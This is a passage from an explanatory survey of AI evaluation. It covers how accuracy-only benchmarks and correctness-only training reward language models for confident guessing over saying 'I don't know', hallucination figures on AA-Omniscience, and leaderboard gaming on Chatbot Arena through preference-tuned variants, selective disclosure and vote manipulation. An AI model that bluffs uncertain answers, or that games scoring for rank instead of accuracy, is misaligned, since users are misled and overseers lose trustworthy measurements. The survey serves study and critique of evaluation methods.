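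Confidence can also become a poorer guide to which answers are correct when the subject matter changes. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers on unfamiliar varieties of a known category, such as a new breed of dog. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were random, fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of four datasets. The researchers conclude that temperature scaling can't repair this. Galil and colleagues found that it often improved the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones, but mainly in underconfident networks, and that it tended to worsen the ranking in overconfident ones.

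Developers can prepare classifiers for some changes in the images they will see. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including reading mammograms and chest X-rays. For single networks, the most effective precaution was to add a few unrelated images to the set used to recalibrate them. But gains on changed images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones. Reporting ECE beside the ImageNet error rate would have revealed the overconfidence of the 2010s, and entrants could have corrected it without dropping in the ranking. To learn whether the correction would still work in a hospital with a different scanner, someone would have had to test it on images from that scanner.

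## Factual question answering and the readiness to say “I don't know”

A classifier in the ImageNet challenge had to name a category even for an image it could not recognise. A language model can decline to answer a question, but it often answers anyway. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a test from November 2025 in which three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the replies expressed doubt.

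Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such guesses persist partly because developers select models and methods by accuracy. Accuracy rewards guessing because a guess may be right, while "I don't know" earns no credit. It is harder to establish how much this has affected the models people use.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One replies "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right.

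| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

The guessing model scores 4 points higher on accuracy but 32 points lower when each error subtracts a point. Accuracy can even rank the less knowledgeable model first. A model that could answer 63 questions without guessing and abstained on the other 37 would still score below the guessing model, which could answer only 60 without guessing.

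Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions. Whatever information the model has, at least one possible answer has some chance, however small, of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then:

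expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is worthwhile only if this is more than the 0 points for abstaining, which means that:

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The guessing model in the example got 10% of its guesses right, so guessing raises its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below one-ninth of a point. At exactly one-ninth, the penalties for its 36 errors cancel out the points from its 4 lucky answers, and both models score 60.

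A tester can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for "I don't know". If an abstention earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, just as with a penalty of 3.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They consider a penalty of 1 better than no penalty but still wrong for many situations. Anthropic has used a penalty of 1 for what it calls a net score.

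### How popular tests grade abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Between them, the leaderboards used ten different tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine of the tests gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and did not test it.

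Ten tests are a small sample, though they overlap heavily with the ones that developers advertise. The complaint applies to some tests more than others. A coding model that submits a faulty patch has not necessarily guessed, and running the project's tests may expose the fault. Guessing matters most on hard factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues did their survey, every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30%, so models were failing more than 70% of the questions and would have earned no credit for abstaining on them.

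Some tests reward caution. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, includes a test of social bias in which the correct answer to some questions is "unknown". One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. But HELM lists this test on its safety leaderboard, not its main one.

SimpleQA was the only factuality test among the 15 benchmarks that developers featured most often in 2025. It consists of 4,326 short factual questions, and its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These categories make it possible to penalise errors, but developers often advertise accuracy alone, which Kalai and colleagues say SimpleQA's creators did not intend.

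They ran SimpleQA on two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini. The last column, calculated from their results, shows correct answers minus errors.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

GPT-5-mini gave 56 fewer false answers per 100 questions, but its accuracy was 4.6 points lower. Deducting about a twelfth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

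GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on ordinary accuracy mainly because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its error rate also rose to 76.7%, almost the same as o4-mini's.

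This comparison also suggests that competition on accuracy does not always make models bluff more. OpenAI released a model that abstained far more than its predecessor, although this lowered its accuracy on a well-known test.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which testers state in each question how they will score errors and abstentions. For example, a question might include the rule that correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A test that doesn't reveal its scoring rule has a closed rubric.

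To see how the rubric might affect a developer's decisions, they tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations on four leading models of the time. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and otherwise replies "I don't know". Answers that a model makes up tend to vary from one attempt to the next, so this check should catch many of them.

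The researchers ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The table shows the results with a closed rubric, before and after adding the check. The error rates can be calculated from the published scores, because a score with a penalty of 1 is accuracy minus error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
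| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check reduced errors in every model, by about two-thirds in three of them. It also withheld some correct answers, which lowered accuracy in all four. A developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it, but one who also subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for every model.

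The penalty produces this reversal even if nobody tells the model about it. Stating the penalty also lets models adjust to it. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The check raised those scores further, to 30 and 26.

The version with the check also scored 1 or 2 points higher when the stated penalty was zero. Abstaining was pointless under that rule, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The result shows that a second attempt can help under either rule, but not that abstaining improves accuracy.

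A change in the prompt alone can raise a model's accuracy figure. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without the check rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess.

The models nearly always abstained more as the stated penalty for a mistake rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, because the models had been told the penalty.

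Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to follow the stated rule in tests and still bluff in ordinary conversation. The experiment also involved no training. It shows which method an accuracy score would favour, but not whether any company has rejected a method because of its accuracy score.

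### Training that rewards only correct answers

Training experiments provide more direct evidence about cause. Developers improve reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. In the simplest version, a program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This trains the model for accuracy, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer.

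In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) created mathematics problems that were unsolvable because necessary information was missing or ambiguous, and measured how often models declined to answer them. Standard reinforcement training made the models better at solving problems, but it could cut the rate at which they declined the unsolvable ones by more than 80%.

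The researchers then mixed in unanswerable problems as 10% of the training data. This restored much of the lost abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions, although the added problems were all mathematical. The models had therefore declined to answer less often because nothing in their training rewarded declining, not because of reinforcement learning as such.

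In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

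Kirichenko and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, but this comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than the mathematics experiment. The reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating solutions from stronger reasoning models. Those solutions nearly always end in an answer, so imitating them could discourage abstention even without a reward for correctness.

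Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their model gives an answer along with a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10% confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

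expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right, so exaggerating or understating its confidence lowers that reward. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Reporting confidence accurately therefore doesn't conflict with choosing the best answer.

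In the experiments, ordinary correctness-only training made calibration worse. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model trained this way had an expected calibration error (the measure used earlier for image classifiers) of 37%. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 3% and about the same accuracy. The new reward also improved calibration on kinds of questions not used in training.

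Good calibration doesn't by itself stop a model from giving false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could be wrong every time and still have a calibration error of zero if it always stated 0% confidence. To prevent false answers, someone has to act on the stated confidence. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, they could withhold any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L). Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error beside accuracy, and in mid-2025 that error was above 70% for most models.

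All three studies show that training for correct answers can damage abstention or calibration, and two show that a different reward or mix of problems prevents much of the damage. The studies used models much smaller than those that lead the rankings today. The leading companies don't publish full details of the rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell how closely their training resembles training that rewards only correct answers.

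### What AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis has tracked accuracy and false answers in commercial models since November 2025. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It produces three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
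- The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to a penalty of 1.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave false answers to 86% of those, or about 37. About 61% of the answers it gave were therefore right.

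GPT-5.5 did, as reported, lead on accuracy. It was also far more likely to give a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer than Claude Opus 4.7 (36%) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (50%). Its net score was about 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 30 with slightly lower accuracy. But GPT-5.5 was no more prone to wrong answers of this kind than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis attributed its 14-point gain over that model mostly to greater knowledge, along with a modest reduction in hallucination.

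The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all failures, including abstentions, so it can rise even when a model makes no additional errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If it then learns ten of the answers on which it used to abstain, it gets 60 right and still gets 25 wrong, but its rate rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

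The rate can also mislead in the other direction. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model that knows very little can reach such a figure by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes a similar point in rejecting the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinating.

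For these reasons, the last column of this table converts the rates into false answers per 100 questions for five models on the original version of the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |

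When the test launched, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it hallucinated less. Claude scored only 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%, and just three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead on the net score because of its much greater knowledge, even though its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

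Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed in the opposite way. It lost a point of accuracy in Artificial Analysis' table but gave about 16 fewer false answers per 100 questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the older model higher.

### The leading models of late 2026

Anthropic's models began to guess more during the summer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but it answered more often when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Claude Fable 5 set a record net score in June, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate.

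Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, most closely matches the guessing arithmetic. It gained 1.8 points of accuracy over Fable 5 but also gave about 1.8 more false answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the two effects cancelled out, leaving the net score unchanged. Fable 5.1 therefore beats its predecessor on accuracy alone, ties with it when each false answer carries a penalty of 1, and would have done slightly worse with a penalty of 3.

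OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher, so false answers must have fallen by nearly half. Astra and Fable 5.1 had almost identical net scores, 44 and 43 at their best settings, although Fable 5.1 was more accurate.

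OpenAI's own figures also showed an improvement, but they are much harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the launch page that OpenAI first reported hallucination rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra, changed them to 9.4% and 2% that afternoon, and later changed them back. OpenAI said it made the corrections to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

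These rates come from an internal test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave hardly any details about it, not even the number of questions. The internal rates aren't directly comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. Both fell substantially from one model to the next, but only the outside test shows how often Astra still answers when it doesn't know.

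In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions, leaving out those that were too easy for models. Most models score lower on the new version, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, which suggests that developers have not gained much by training on the public ones.

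In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67), according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference implies about 12 false answers per 100 questions. Since the model failed on 21 questions in 100, its hallucination rate, the share of those failures that were false answers, must be about 57%. That is still more than half, but the model failed on far fewer questions than GPT-5.5 did.

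By contrast, Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, each had a hallucination rate of 4% at one of their settings, the lowest in the table. That is at most about 4 false answers per 100 questions. At that setting, Carbon's accuracy can't have been above about 66%, because its net score would then have been among the three best, which all belong to versions of Fable 5.2.

Which of these models is better depends on how much an error matters. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 3, its score would fall to about 43, and Carbon would score higher if Carbon's accuracy were above roughly 49%. Users who would rather get no answer than a wrong one may reasonably prefer the less accurate model.

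Some leading models still combine high accuracy with frequent bluffing, but this is no longer true of all of them. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the leading models became more accurate, while their hallucination rates moved both up and down. Under the definitions used here, this is closer to drift than to a steady decline in honesty about what they don't know.

### Other causes, and improvement under the same scoring

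Hallucination begins in pretraining, before any benchmark can influence a model. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that learning to predict text leads to errors even if the text contains no falsehoods. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite scoring as a reason why post-training has not removed these errors.

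Researchers have proposed many other causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the work, lists randomness in how models choose words, rare facts in the training data, and mistakes that lead to further mistakes. A model's design can also cause errors unrelated to bluffing. For example, language models process text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. Penalizing errors might lead such a model to abstain, but it would not fix the model's inability to count letters.

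The more serious objection is that hallucination fell in some models even though most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra all bluffed less than their predecessors. If accuracy scores made bluffing inevitable, Google would not have released a model that scored a point lower on accuracy than its predecessor but made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

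These cases show that competition on accuracy does not always increase hallucination, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that it puts developers who reduce hallucination at a disadvantage. In the experiment with four models, the check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, and a company may still accept such a loss to satisfy customers or protect its reputation. Astra's gain in accuracy shows that a developer can sometimes avoid the loss altogether, since a model that has learned more facts can guess less without becoming less accurate.

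The scoring also changed during this period. By September 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the most prominent headline scores, included AA-Omniscience, so a company that reduced hallucinations could rise in a general ranking as well as a specialist one. This may have contributed to the improvement at Google and OpenAI, but the timing and the scores are not enough to distinguish its effect from that of the companies' other reasons for wanting fewer errors.

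Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights in the current version of the index as 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for 100% minus the hallucination rate. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest would raise its score by guessing only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives the same threshold.

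The threshold changes as models improve, because the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. A model that gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9, roughly as Fable 5.2 does, gains about 10.04 index points from the two components. If it learned the answer to one of the questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its total from the two components would fall to 10.00 points. The index therefore slightly penalises this model for replacing an honest "I don't know" with a correct answer. Scoring false answers as a share of all questions would remove this effect.

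## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) ranks models by users' votes. A voter may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong, whereas a tester with an answer key can penalise false statements. The site has also been the subject of a well-documented dispute over how companies compete for rank.

### From votes to a rating

Arena calls each comparison of two anonymous answers a battle. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect the visitor's choice.

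A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of competitors from paired contests. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, and Arena converts them to the Elo scale. If R is a model's rating on that scale, the formula becomes:

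P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA) / 400))

A model rated 1500 should therefore win 64% of its battles against a model rated 1400, even if the two have never met. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would usually beat C.

Chatbot Arena gives each model one rating, which can't show why users preferred it. A model that wins 64% of its battles because it is more accurate gets the same rating as one that wins 64% because its answers are longer and friendlier. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that such rankings measure people's preferences and don't directly measure accuracy or technical ability. Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, describes its own ranking the same way.

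### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate a model's style from the substance of its answers. It added four style features to the Bradley–Terry formula: length, headings, bold text and lists. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the new formula is:

P(A beats B) = σ(ξA − ξB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, then rescaled. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

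Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in rescaled length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks substantially. Three of the models below were ranked sixth before it, since statistically tied models could share a rank.

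| Model | Rank by votes alone | Rank after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style can't explain the whole ranking, since the leader stayed in first place after the adjustment. The adjustment may also remove credit a model has earned. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more likely to be right. Because the study used existing votes and did not vary length at random, it can't show how much of the preference for long answers was a preference for better ones.

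In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using one of Google's models to label the tone of each chatbot's answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

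Adjusting for tone, emojis and formatting together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. These results are observational too, and cheerful answers may have been better in other ways.

Voters' tastes also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently for models that search the web, so in August 2025 the site made the unadjusted ranking the default again for those models.

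### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". This score put Llama 4 Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison at first thought the released model held this rank, then added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* because the version on the leaderboard was different.

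Arena responded in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard.

The battles show that the ranked version won votes with answers that The Decoder describes as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version was more concise and lacked the emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. AINews reported that Arena later ranked the released version below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

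Meta said that it often tried different variants and that it had optimised this one for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

The gap between the two versions is good evidence that tuning a model for human preference can raise it many places on the leaderboard. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from emojis, length or better content, because the versions differed in several ways at once. It also doesn't show that competition made the released model worse. The version that developers could download was the plainer one, so the contest distorted the advertised score in this case.

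### Private tests and selective disclosure

Meta had tried many other versions on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, the researchers also collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had 10, the small start-up Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

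The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site to test what a developer could gain by publishing only its best result. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this and argues that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, and the margins for the two different variants also overlap slightly. But a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

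The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. The paper's figures for its simulation are inconsistent. In one passage it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived.

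The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. New votes remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the part due to picking a variant that voters actually prefer. LMArena considers the second part a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on what voters like about the variant, which could be its accuracy or just its length.

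The organisers also denied favouritism. They said their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. They had helped Cohere, the company where many of the paper's researchers worked, to test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges, and the study began because its staff suspected that the site was showing their model too rarely.

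### Training on users' requests and votes

Each battle sends a user's request to two models, so developers whose models appear more often see more of what users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data, Google 19.2%, 83 open-weight models a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, a combined 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as open.

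Old requests are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The researchers then tested what a developer could gain by training on such data. They trained three versions of one base model with about 7 billion weights, using the same number of steps for each and changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

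| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In this experiment, the win rate more than doubled, while academic knowledge, which was not the target, hardly changed. The researchers did not report whether the models hallucinated more or became worse calibrated.

LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge, GPT-4o, and no human votes. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation need not hold for a model trained on Arena data, because the model might have learned to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people would.

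Arena has since published more direct evidence, although for image generation. In October 2026 it described a training method that combines 5 million of its users' votes with rewards for meeting written criteria. The method raised the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live leaderboard. Training on users' votes can therefore raise a model's rank among human voters, though the written criteria also contributed.

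Developers may soon need fewer human voters for this. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site introduced rankings by reward models in July 2026. These models are trained to predict which answer users would prefer. If users favour long or cheerful answers, a reward model will tend to learn the same preference unless its designers correct for it.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since adopted rules that would have caught the Maverick mismatch. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score at launch for a model it has not yet fully released must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. The site also publishes a list of the models it has retired, which answers another complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper found that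 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it first tested the model anonymously, until enough people have voted on the public version. The organisers had originally promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. In November 2025, Arena began to show the best and worst rank that each model could have, given the margins of error.

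Arena has also changed how it counts votes. In July 2025 it began to limit how often the most repetitive requests could count, which removed about 10% of votes, and improved its filter for conversations in which users try to find out a model's name. In May 2026 it started to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The rating formula now corrects for both biases.

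Arena did not adopt the paper's main recommendations, which were to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Developers can still test several unreleased models and receive the results privately. Arena also gives them data from the test conversations to help them improve their models. The new rules deal with lucky scores and mismatched versions, but a developer can still release whichever variant voters like best.

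### How a few votes can change the order

Someone could also raise a model's rank without changing the model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of manipulation with about 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models. Supporters of a model could vote dishonestly or choose requests that suit it, and developers could enter extra models that hurt its rivals. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places. The largest gain, 45 places, came from combining extra models with chosen requests.

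These are maximum gains, and some models hardly moved. The easiest to promote were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. For ethical reasons, the researchers used simulations instead of trying to influence the live rankings. They added as many as 10,000 votes or requests, about a tenth of the total, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a tenth would be about half a million. Its smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are much closer in size to the dataset in the study.

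Far fewer votes are enough if someone can choose them with hindsight. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) shows that reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model came first. Random changes on a similar scale barely affected the order. Many of the fragile positions belonged to models that were already nearly tied. Making the new order hold beyond the margins of error took on average 13 times as many changes.

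Careless voters, like dishonest ones, can distort a ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) noted that Arena's filters at the time mainly targeted bots and did little to separate good votes from bad. In September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters' accounts, balancing the topics of requests and giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This weighting reduced the largest gain from entering extra models, from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81.

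### Whether votes track accuracy

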